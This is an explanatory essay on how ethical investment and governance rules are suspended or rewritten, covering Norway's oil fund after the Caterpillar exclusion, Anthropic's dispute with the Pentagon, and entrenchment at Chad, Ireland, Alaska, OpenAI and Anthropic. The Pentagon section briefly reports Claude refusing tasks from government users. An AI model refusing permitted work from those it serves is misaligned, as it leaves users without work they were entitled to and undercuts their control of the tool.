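In early August 2025 the newspaper Aftenposten reported that the fund owned about 2 percent of Bet Shemesh Engines, an Israeli company that services fighter jet engines, and had bought more shares during the war in Gaza. An outside manager working for Norges Bank had picked the stock. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked the Bank to review its Israeli holdings. Within a week the Bank decided to end its contracts with outside managers in Israel and to sell its shares in 11 of the 61 Israeli companies it had invested in. All 11 were outside its benchmark index.

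The Bank made these sales as an ordinary investor, so nobody had to establish that the 11 companies had done anything wrong. Norway was due to hold an election on 8 September, and the Socialist Left Party said it would support a Labour government only if the fund sold its shares in companies involved in Israel's warfare in Gaza. At this stage, most of the pressure on the fund was to exclude more companies.

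### Caterpillar

On 25 August the Bank announced that it had excluded Caterpillar and five Israeli banks. Its Caterpillar stake was worth over $2 billion, about three times as much as its stakes in the five banks combined.

The Council on Ethics had advised the exclusion because Israel's army was using Caterpillar's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully in Gaza and the West Bank. It found that Caterpillar had done nothing to prevent this and that deliveries to Israel were about to resume. The deliveries mattered because the Council assesses the risk of future violations.

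KLP, a large Norwegian pension company, had sold its Caterpillar shares, worth about $70 million, in June 2024 for much the same reason. The sale attracted little attention in Washington. When the state's own fund sold a stake worth thirty times as much a year later, American politicians saw it as an act of the Norwegian state.

The US State Department said in early September that it was troubled by the decision, which it said rested on illegitimate claims. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested tariffs on Norway and visa refusals for the people who run the fund. At the time, Norway was trying to negotiate its way out of a 15 percent American tariff. Stoltenberg answered that Norges Bank had made the decision and that it wasn't political. He was right, but a foreign senator has little reason to care how Norway divides responsibility between its ministry and central bank.

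The US ambassador had already publicly criticised the fund in 2006 for excluding Walmart, and Norway kept its rules. But the fund was then worth less than a tenth of its current value. Reuters reports that more than half of its investments are in the United States. A panel of three experts later warned that political conflict could expose the fund to higher taxes, regulatory interference or even confiscation abroad, GMT8 Press reported.

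An annual American tax of 0.1 percent on half of the fund's NOK 22,014 billion would cost Norway about NOK 11 billion a year. That is more than twice the estimated NOK 4.5 billion a year that the fund loses by excluding companies on its list. The United States has not imposed such a tax, but given these amounts, a finance minister might worry more about retaliation than about losing Caterpillar's dividends.

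### The fear about technology companies

Stoltenberg gave a different reason for stopping the Council, saying that it might soon recommend selling the fund's shares in some of the largest companies in the world, which would conflict with the fund's purpose as a broad global index fund, according to Tollersrud (2026) in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*. The Caterpillar precedent worried him because, if a company contributes to violations by knowingly letting an army have its standard machines, a company that knowingly sells the army standard computing services might too.

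The fear had some basis. Google and Amazon have had a joint contract since 2021 to supply Israel's government with cloud computing. In July 2025 Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, named Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alongside Caterpillar in a report on companies that profit from Israel's occupation.

These three technology companies were together worth nearly $10 trillion at the end of 2025. If the fund owned 1.3 percent of each, a little less than its average stake in a company, its shares were worth about NOK 1,300 billion, or 6 percent of the fund. Adding Apple and Meta, which the economist Sigve Tjøtta also counts among the army's suppliers, would bring the figure to nearly 10 percent.

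Selling these shares wouldn't lose that money, because the Bank would reinvest it. The cost depends on how the companies perform afterwards:

cost in return = share of the fund × (their return − return on the replacements).

If Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft returned 5 percentage points a year more than their replacements, excluding them would cost the fund 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 percentage points a year. That is about NOK 64 billion in the first year, some 14 times the cost of the existing list. After ten years, the fund and the amount the government could withdraw from it would both be about 3 percent smaller than otherwise. The fund pays for about 27 percent of the 2026 budget, so for a budget that relied on it to the same extent, the gap would be 0.03 × 27, or roughly 0.8 percent of the budget.

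That is a lot of money, but Norway's welfare state could survive losing it. The fund's value fell by ten times as much in the third quarter of 2026. The technology companies might also do worse than their replacements, in which case Norway would gain. Stoltenberg's argument is stronger as a point about the fund's purpose. Without its largest companies, the fund would follow the market less closely, and its results would depend more on a decision made for non-financial reasons.

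His argument also omits that Norges Bank, not the Council, decided on exclusions. If the Council had recommended excluding Microsoft, the Bank could have chosen observation or talks instead. Microsoft soon gave it a good reason to do so when, in September 2025, it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, the kind of change engagement is supposed to bring about. But the Bank would have had to explain its choice, and the Council's accusation against Microsoft would have become public whatever the Bank decided. The suspension prevented this as well as a forced sale.

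### Three days in November

On 4 November 2025 the Storting, Norway's parliament, asked the government to review the fund's ethical framework. Three days later the government appointed Svein Gjedrem's commission and put interim rules in place. In its press release, the government cited the most serious security situation since the Second World War, long supply chains and the blurred line between military and civilian technology. It also said that in 2021 the Storting had unanimously called the fund's two ethical objectives, earning a return and avoiding grave wrongs, equally important.

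The interim rules list the same kinds of wrongdoing as grounds for concern but remove the main consequence. Under the old guidelines, the Council looked for companies that the fund should exclude or observe. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance, it now identifies them "with an aim to potentially inform ownership activities". The Council can no longer:

- recommend that the Bank exclude a company
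- recommend that the Bank place a company under observation
- publish its findings about a newly identified company.

The Council can still open cases, question companies and recommend that the Bank readmit an excluded company. The Bank may attend the Council's meetings with companies. This should save both some work, but it may make a company's staff less willing to speak freely to the investigators.

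The Bank also lost power, since it can't exclude any company on ethical grounds, even in the simplest cases. If a cigarette maker or a producer of cluster bombs listed its shares, the Council would report it as a candidate for engagement, the measure least likely to work on it. The government was worried about the hardest cases of conduct, but it also suspended the rules on products.

In a letter, the Ministry asked for enhanced due diligence in countries where conditions could change quickly, for instance because of war. This request addressed the Bet Shemesh affair better than anything else in the interim rules.

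### What the Gjedrem commission proposed

The commission delivered its 430-page report, *En ansvarlig, finansiell forvaltning* (Responsible Financial Management), NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). The table compares the report's main proposals with the earlier rules.

| | Until November 2025 | Interim rules | Commission's proposal |
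|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Ethics | Recommends exclusion or observation | Informs Norges Bank about companies | Assesses the risk but recommends no measure |
| Norges Bank | Decides, usually on the Council's advice | Engages, or sells within its investment mandate | Chooses the measure, normally starting with engagement |
| Nuclear weapons makers | Barred from the fund | Old exclusions stand, but the Bank can't add new ones | Allowed if based in the US, Britain or France |
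| What the public learns about a new exclusion | The decision and the Council's full advice | Nothing, as there are none | The decision and the reasons, but not the Council's advice |

The last row combines two accounts. NHH, the business school where one commission member works, reports that exclusions and the reasons for them should stay public. Tollersrud writes that the Council's advice to the Bank would not stay public. Both can be true if the Bank publishes its own reasons, but readers could then no longer compare the Council's findings with the Bank's decision.

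The best argument for the new division of labour is that the Council's advice never included talks with the company, even though talks might sometimes have helped the victims most. The Bank knows which companies listen to their shareholders, and it would be free to start with talks.

The commission also thinks that the Bank should plan for conflicts that turn into wars and rehearse its response. In 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided that the fund should sell its Russian shares, but foreigners could no longer trade in Moscow. A rehearsal might have led the Bank to sell its shares sooner.

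### Allied warheads

The nuclear proposal caused the biggest row. It would let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for NATO's three nuclear powers. The commission presents this as an exception to a ban that otherwise stays in place. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) describes it more bluntly in the title of *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. ICAN's description is closer to the practical effect, because many of the companies excluded on nuclear grounds are American or European.

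Supporters of the suspension argue that Norway should not refuse to own companies its defence depends on. Norway is buying frigates from BAE Systems, which the fund is barred from owning. According to Norway's News in English, Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party called this "meaningless" and said the fund should secure Norwegians' welfare rather than serve foreign policy.

Yet the exception depends on foreign policy more than the ban did. The old rule applied to weapons that violate fundamental humanitarian principles in normal use, which French warheads do as much as Chinese ones. The new rule would also depend on which country owns the warheads. If Norway fell out with an ally, companies there could breach the guidelines without changing anything they made. A government that wants foreigners to see its fund as purely financial would be taking a risk by writing its alliances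 into the ethical guidelines.

Raymond Johansen, a Labour veteran who leads the aid organisation Norsk Folkehjelp, said that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity hasn't understood the risk they pose today. The Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Neither answers Stoltenberg's charge of inconsistency, though a country can rely on nuclear weapons for its defence without wanting to profit from investing in them.

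Tollersrud also reports a broader objection from Martin Sandbu, a Norwegian commentator at the Financial Times, who thinks weakening the Council invites political interests in Norway and abroad to press the authorities harder. An independent council lets a minister tell an angry senator or demonstrator that the decision wasn't his. That excuse didn't work well in September 2025, but if Norges Bank takes over more of the judgment, senators and demonstrators will know whom to lobby.

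### The votes and the consultation

The parties mostly divided along familiar lines. The Greens called the nuclear proposal completely crazy, and the Socialist Left's leader, Kirsti Bergstø, said it showed that pausing the Council had been a mistake. The Liberals thought it "enormously problematic". The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, and the Progress Party responded positively.

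Labour holds 53 of the Storting's 169 seats and Progress 47, so the two could pass the proposal together. But Labour relies on four smaller parties to pass its budget, and the five have 88 seats, three more than a majority requires. If either the Greens, with eight seats, or the Socialist Left, with nine, withdrew its support, the budget would fail. This gives the proposal's opponents more influence over the fund than their seats alone would give them. The leader of Labour's own youth wing also opposes investing in nuclear weapons makers.

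The trade union confederation LO (2026) reported that Stoltenberg had told it the framework from 2027 would be based on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines. Those standards cover more companies but put engagement with them before selling their shares. If Stoltenberg keeps his word, the Council could identify more companies than before, including the technology companies, while the Bank excludes fewer.

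Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said on the day the report came out that the government would consult on it before forming an opinion. Norwegian consultations normally last three months, so a government proposal is unlikely before 2027. As of early December 2026, the commission's report remains advice and the interim rules still apply.

### Failed rules, costly rules or an overreaching Council

Critics of the suspension tend to think the ethics rules worked until they became expensive. Its defenders more often think the rules had failed as the world became more dangerous, or that the Council had stretched them too far. We can test these explanations against the government's choices in November 2025.

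If the Council had overreached, the government could simply have narrowed the criteria for companies whose standard products end up with an army, and told the Council to follow the new wording. Instead it kept the criteria and also took away Norges Bank's power to exclude companies, although the Bank's only fault, on this view, was agreeing with the Council. The Caterpillar case did go further than the earlier exclusion of Elbit Systems, which had supplied surveillance equipment for a specific and unlawful barrier. But the Council was applying an existing framework, because the second ethics committee, under Ola Mestad, had accepted a looser link between a company and violations that were especially grave and foreseeable.

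The claim that the rules had failed has more support. The fund bought shares in a company that serviced fighter jets during a war, and this became a public issue only through a newspaper. The Council had nine staff and 143 cases about war and conflict. But these are failures of speed and capacity. Suspending exclusions does not help the fund notice a company like Bet Shemesh sooner, and a government that wanted to fix these problems would have given the Council more investigators.

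The remaining explanation is cost, which best fits the timing and Stoltenberg's own words. For years the conduct-based exclusions had cost little and had even raised the fund's return. They became a problem when they angered the country where most of the fund's money is invested and seemed likely to reach its largest holdings. The government then stopped the exclusions but left the list of wrongs intact, as one would expect if it objected to the cost of excluding companies rather than to the ethical standards.

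This needn't be hypocritical. The Graver committee's standard allowed staying involved for very good reasons, and a finance minister may sincerely think the fund's security is one. But Norway never worked out in advance how much return it would give up, or what size of company was too big to drop, so it had to decide in a few weeks under an American threat. The people whose homes the bulldozers had destroyed had no part in the decision.

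### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest case at an AI developer came a few months later. The US Department of Defense had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two limits. The Pentagon could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology drawn from the appeals court's opinion:

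- In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
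- On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Before the formal determination, the government had gone further in public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes orders requiring every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from any business with the company, even non-military business.

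The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. If so, Anthropic's limits wouldn't have interfered with the Pentagon's plans, and one may wonder why it fought them so hard.

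The Pentagon seems to have feared losing control over much more than those two uses. A commander would want to know before an operation how a supplier interprets its contract. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Claude had also refused tasks from government users more than once, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

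Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon already had, and that the government was punishing it for its views. It could also make the simpler argument that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Pentagon used a rarely invoked security statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

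### Two courts and two labels

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in late March and set aside the designation under the narrower law on 27 August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

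The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other label, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of an army at war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the order. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

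The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Anthropic argued that this meant sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that the company's motives might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't help Anthropic's case, because the company shapes each new version of Claude in training and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

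Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. To her, "manipulate" seemed to mean something deceptive, because the same law also lists sabotage and malicious functions. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

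Her reading seems more sensible for a law about security threats. A supplier that openly states what its product won't do is less dangerous than one that hides a fault, because the buyer can plan around the limit. Still, the majority had a point specific to AI. A bulldozer works the same way after its manufacturer changes its mind, but an AI developer can train its next model to refuse something the current one does.

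On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision threatened all defence contractors.

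Krumins (2026) recorded in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A victory would come late anyway. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified work off Claude by the following month. The Pentagon could evidently replace even one of the most capable models within about seven months. Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of uses the company objected to, but probably did little to keep the military from pursuing those uses with another supplier's model.

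### What the two disputes have in common

In both disputes, an ethical limit became difficult to keep when it affected what an army could do with a general-purpose product, and most of the pressure came from the American government. Norway suspended its ethics rules before Washington had imposed any penalty, while Anthropic kept its two limits and was penalized.

Anthropic's limits were narrow and written down in advance, so it could roughly estimate what they would cost. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's yearly sales at its September 2025 rate, though the label also put business with defence contractors at risk. Norway's criteria covered any company that contributed to a serious violation, and no minister could tell how much of the fund they might eventually affect. An open-ended rule like Norway's protects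 more people but gives those in charge more reason to fear it, so the comparison does not by itself show that Anthropic had the stronger principles.

The two also differ in who bore the cost. Anthropic's executives could accept a loss on behalf of investors who had bought into a company with a public benefit in its charter. Stoltenberg was responsible for money that pays for hospitals and pensions, and he answered to voters who depend on them.

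The limits in the two cases also differed in their democratic backing. Norway's elected parliament reconsidered a rule it had endorsed, while in the United States a private company tried to hold the government to limits that no voter had approved. Katsas wrote that in a republic "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of such technology. A reader who thinks Norway's parliament was entitled to relax its own rules may find it awkward to approve when a company overrules an elected government.

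Anthropic declined to supply a tool for two purposes, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from doing anything. Norway had likewise long declined to invest in cigarette makers, which didn't prevent anyone from smoking. A government's right to decide how its army fights doesn't obviously include a right to every company's help. The harder objection is that nobody outside Anthropic had required these limits, and its executives were as free to drop them on 26 February as to keep them.

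Anthropic could at least ask a judge whether its penalty was lawful. Norway's Council could not do this when it lost its role, and neither could the people in Gaza and the West Bank whom its advice on Caterpillar was meant to protect.

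## How easily a mandate can be rewritten

Norway's ethics rules had lasted almost 21 years when the government suspended them in November 2025, three days after a vote in parliament. It could act so fast because the rules had very little entrenchment, meaning any feature that makes a rule hard for those in power to change or repeal. How entrenched a rule is depends on:

- who can amend it, and whether they are the people it restrains
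- how large a majority they need
- how long they must wait between proposing a change and making it
- what the change costs them in money, reputation or allies
- who can ask a court to stop them.

Requiring a second body's consent can make a rule much more likely to last. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that the people in charge want to drop a rule. If they can do so alone, the chance that it lasts thirty years is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If another body must agree, and does so half the time, the chance rises to 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. With a third body that also agrees half the time, it is 0.975³⁰, or 47 percent. But this assumes that the bodies decide independently. If the same person appoints all three, the rule is hardly safer than if one body could drop it alone.

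### Chad's fund for future generations

In the 1990s Chad had oil but no way to get it to the sea. A group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil planned a $3.7 billion pipeline through Cameroon, and the World Bank agreed to lend money for it if Chad first passed a law on how it would spend its revenue.

Chad's 1999 law on oil revenue looked strict. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*, direct oil revenue had to go into a Citibank account in London, with 10 percent set aside in a fund for future generations. Most of the rest was for health, education and other anti-poverty work. A committee of officials and civil society representatives had to approve the spending, the Mail & Guardian reported.

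Oil began to flow in 2003. In October 2005, Chad's government told the World Bank that it planned to scrap the fund and spend more on security, according to *Chad Backs Out of Pledge*. Parliament passed the changes in late December. On 6 January 2006 the Bank withheld new loans and suspended $124 million for eight projects, but President Idriss Déby signed the law anyway, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The Chadian experiment*. The government moved the fund's $36 million into its general budget. It could also now spend 30 percent of the revenue without the committee's approval, up from 15 percent.

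The suspended loans were worth more than three times as much as the fund, but besides the fund's money, Déby gained more freedom in spending all future oil revenue, at a time when prices were rising and rebels threatened his government. The oil minister said the change was about "adapting it to the needs of the moment", according to Oil & Gas News' *Chad rejects law change objections*.

The safeguards had depended on the Bank's money, and the Bank had most of its influence before it lent any. Once the pipeline was finished, the Bank could punish Chad but couldn't take the pipeline away, and Chad's parliament could still repeal the law by an ordinary vote. VOA's *Chadian Lawmakers Relax Oil Money Controls Over World Bank Protest* reported that the Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, called the repeal a material breach of their agreement, but the breach didn't invalidate the repeal. The two sides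 reached a compromise on poverty spending later in 2006, without bringing back the fund. In 2008 Chad repaid its pipeline loans early and the Bank withdrew.

Some Chadians objected too. According to ICFTU's *Chad*, the country's trade union federation criticised both the government and the Bank. The federation said it would have accepted a narrower change that extended the law to new oilfields, but it had no way to insist on that version. The law had given outsiders in Washington far more power to defend the fund than it had given the people whose children would have received the money.

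### Ireland's pension reserve

Ireland's government did something similar, for a much better reason. An act of 2000 set up the National Pensions Reserve Fund to help pay for pensions from 2025 until at least 2055. The state had to pay in 1 percent of national income a year and could take nothing out before 2025. By 2009 these annual payments had added up to €11.9 billion, on top of €6.5 billion the state had set aside earlier, according to a written answer published by the Oireachtas (2015), the Irish parliament.

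Then the banks ran out of capital. On 11 February 2009 the government announced that the fund would buy €3.5 billion of preference shares in each of the two largest, Allied Irish Bank and Bank of Ireland. The finance minister told the Oireachtas (2009) that €4 billion of the total would come from the fund's existing money and €3 billion from contributions for 2009 and 2010, paid early. The fund's managers had no duty to rescue the banks, so parliament passed an act that let the minister direct them to do so. The act took effect on 30 March, 47 days after the announcement (Irish Statute Book).

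The following year, the minister could still tell the Oireachtas (2010) that "No withdrawals have been made from the Fund". This was true because the fund had bought shares instead. The purchase got around the rule, which covered withdrawals but made no provision for a minister choosing the investments.

Parliament loosened the rules again in December 2010, and the fund eventually put about €20.7 billion into the two banks. Better Regulation's *Establishment of National Pensions Reserve Fund* gives the amended text of the law, which lists the fund's purposes, starting with investments directed by the minister and ending with pensions. The government closed the fund in 2014 and moved what was left into a new one for investing in the Irish economy.

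It is hard to say the government was wrong. If the fund had been untouchable, Ireland would have had to borrow the same billions at crisis rates while owning foreign shares, and the future pensioners would have had to repay that debt. But the original act had no exception for emergencies, so ministers wrote one when they were desperate, and it was very wide.

Ireland has since tried writing an exception into the rules in advance. In 2024 it created two new savings funds. According to NTMA's *Future Ireland Funds*, the state expects to pay €2 billion a year into one of them until 2030, and the finance minister may skip a year if the economy or public finances deteriorate badly, but only with the approval of the government and the lower house of parliament. An ordinary majority could still repeal this arrangement too, but a government in a moderately bad year now has less reason to do so because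 it can legally pause contributions.

### Alaska's constitution

Alaska protected its oil savings much more strongly. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters must approve any change to these rules. They have held for fifty years. The fund was worth $89.3 billion in April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

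The amendment doesn't protect the fund's earnings. They go into a separate account, the earnings reserve, and the legislature can spend them by a simple majority. Since the 1980s, the legislature has spent them mainly on a yearly dividend to residents, set by a formula in state law.

In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by half, which cost each resident about $1,000. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the state's supreme court unanimously rejected their claims the next year, the Courthouse News Service reported. Under the ruling, as summarised by the Alaska Department of Law, the legislature has to appropriate the earnings each year like other money, and the governor can strike out or reduce the amount. The formula in state law therefore didn't guarantee a dividend.

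Alaskans have argued about the earnings ever since. By 2021 the earnings paid for more than 65 percent of state government, according to the Alaska Senate's *Protecting the Permanent Fund and Following the Law*, so dividends compete with schools and the police for money. The constitution kept politicians from spending the principal, so they turned to the earnings, which it didn't protect. If they empty the earnings reserve, Alaska could run short of cash while owning tens of billions of dollars it can't legally spend.

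Alaskans could at least take the question to court. The senator lost, but the ruling made public where the protection ended. Nobody in Chad or Ireland could get a court to rule on whether future beneficiaries had a claim to the money.

### OpenAI's profit cap, board and Foundation

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could keep up to $1 billion.

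The cap was a contract between OpenAI and its investors, so they could agree to loosen it without the consent of the people who stood to gain from the surplus. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would increase it more than sixfold in ten years. The restructuring of October 2025 abolished caps. If our investor's stake grows to $3 billion, the old terms would have sent $2 billion of it to the nonprofit, but the investor now keeps all of it. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, instead got 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation could still become extremely rich, but it gave up its claim to nearly all the gains in the case where AI makes a few investors enormously wealthy.

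Investors had pushed for the change. SoftBank, for example, could have cut a $40 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's old promise had become expensive to keep.

The nonprofit's control of the company had also proved weaker than it looked. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. No rule had changed, but later directors know what may happen if they use their power. Former directors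 testified that Altman had misled them when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial (Fortune, 2026). The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. The two officials could have gone to court because a charity was giving up control, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep it. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the final terms, OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

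Like the World Bank, the attorneys general had the most influence before they gave their approval, though unlike the Bank they can still sue. A bigger weakness may be that the Foundation and the company it controls had almost the same directors. When the restructuring closed, only one of the Foundation's directors was not also on the company's board, and the terms required just one more such director within a year. By the arithmetic above, a second body with so many of the same members adds very little protection.

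### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic gave the job of watching the board to outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They elect most of the directors through a single special share, Class T, and choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them authority over daily management and strategy. If they think Anthropic is releasing models too fast, their main remedy is to appoint different directors.

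They can also lose their majority through neglect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described several ways the trust could be changed from the beginning, one of which didn't require the trustees' consent. A large enough majority of stockholders could amend it, and the required majority would increase over the years as AI became more powerful. This was sensible because it made the trust easy to correct while it was an experiment and harder to remove when it mattered most. But Anthropic didn't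 publish the percentages, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had any real power. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees could act freely only as long as those investors didn't object.

Anthropic's plan for a stock market listing, first filed in October 2026, adds another power, a special Class F share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters outside the trust's control. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the share. Under the prospectus, Anthropic issues it just before the offering closes. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven can decide how to use it.

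The founders own a small part of the company relative to those votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 847 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of Anthropic but still 50.1 percent of the votes. New share issues can't dilute their voting power. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes follow those of the public shareholders. Their special share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

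Under Delaware law, a company can normally change its charter only if the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it. To remove "the long-term benefit of humanity" from its charter, Anthropic would therefore need the support of the board, most of whose members the trustees chose, and the founders' votes. Either group can block the change, which protects the purpose quite well against impatient investors.

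This protection depends on the trust surviving. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In 2023 the override existed to protect investors from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trustees are supposed to watch now hold it. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so the main test of the trustees may still be years away.

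### Who can change what

| Rule | Who can change it | What they need | Who could object in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's ethical guidelines | Ministry of Finance | Support in parliament | In practice, nobody |
| Chad's fund for future generations | Parliament and president | An ordinary majority | In practice, nobody |
| Ireland's pension reserve | Parliament | An ordinary majority | In practice, nobody |
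| Alaska's principal | Legislature and voters | Two-thirds of each house, then a majority of voters | Residents |
| Alaska's earnings | Legislature and governor | An ordinary majority, subject to veto | Residents, who lost in 2017 |
| The OpenAI Foundation's control | The Foundation and the company | Advance notice to two attorneys general | The attorneys general |
| Anthropic's charter purpose | Board and stockholders | A board majority and the founders' votes | Large stockholders |
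| Anthropic's trust | Founders and employees, according to Mowshowitz | Both groups' agreement | The company and some long-term stockholders |
| Developers' use restrictions | Each company's executives | Nothing | In practice, nobody |

The developers have protected their broad purposes better than Norway, Chad or Ireland protected their rules. But whether an army gets a model usually depends on the developer's use restrictions, which aren't entrenched, and rarely on a purpose such as benefiting humanity. Google dropped its list of forbidden applications and OpenAI dropped its ban on military use without needing anyone's permission. As in Alaska, the pressure for change falls on the rules that the founding document doesn't fix.

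### The case against locking rules in

If nobody can change a rule, nobody can correct what its writers missed. Norway added limits on coal to its fund's guidelines in 2016 and a criterion on arms sales in 2021, because experience had shown that the earlier guidelines missed serious wrongs. If the original guidelines had been as hard to amend as Alaska's constitution, the fund might still own the coal companies. AI changes much faster than coal mining, so a rule about AI written in 2019 would probably have regulated the wrong things by 2026.

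In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation had the right to bind the next, and used life expectancy tables to calculate that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people could hardly plan their lives if their laws kept expiring, and that some of what one generation does, such as fighting a war of independence, benefits the later generations that inherit the debt. Neither would have much liked Anthropic's share structure, because Jefferson wanted the living to decide and Madison wanted those in power to be accountable.

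Entrenchment can protect people as well as rules. The philosopher Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Elster later had doubts about the comparison, and quoted the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people try to bind only others. Anthropic's founders have bound investors and left themselves fairly free. They may well use that freedom better than investors would, but if they don't, public shareholders can't vote them out and the trustees can only pick directors.

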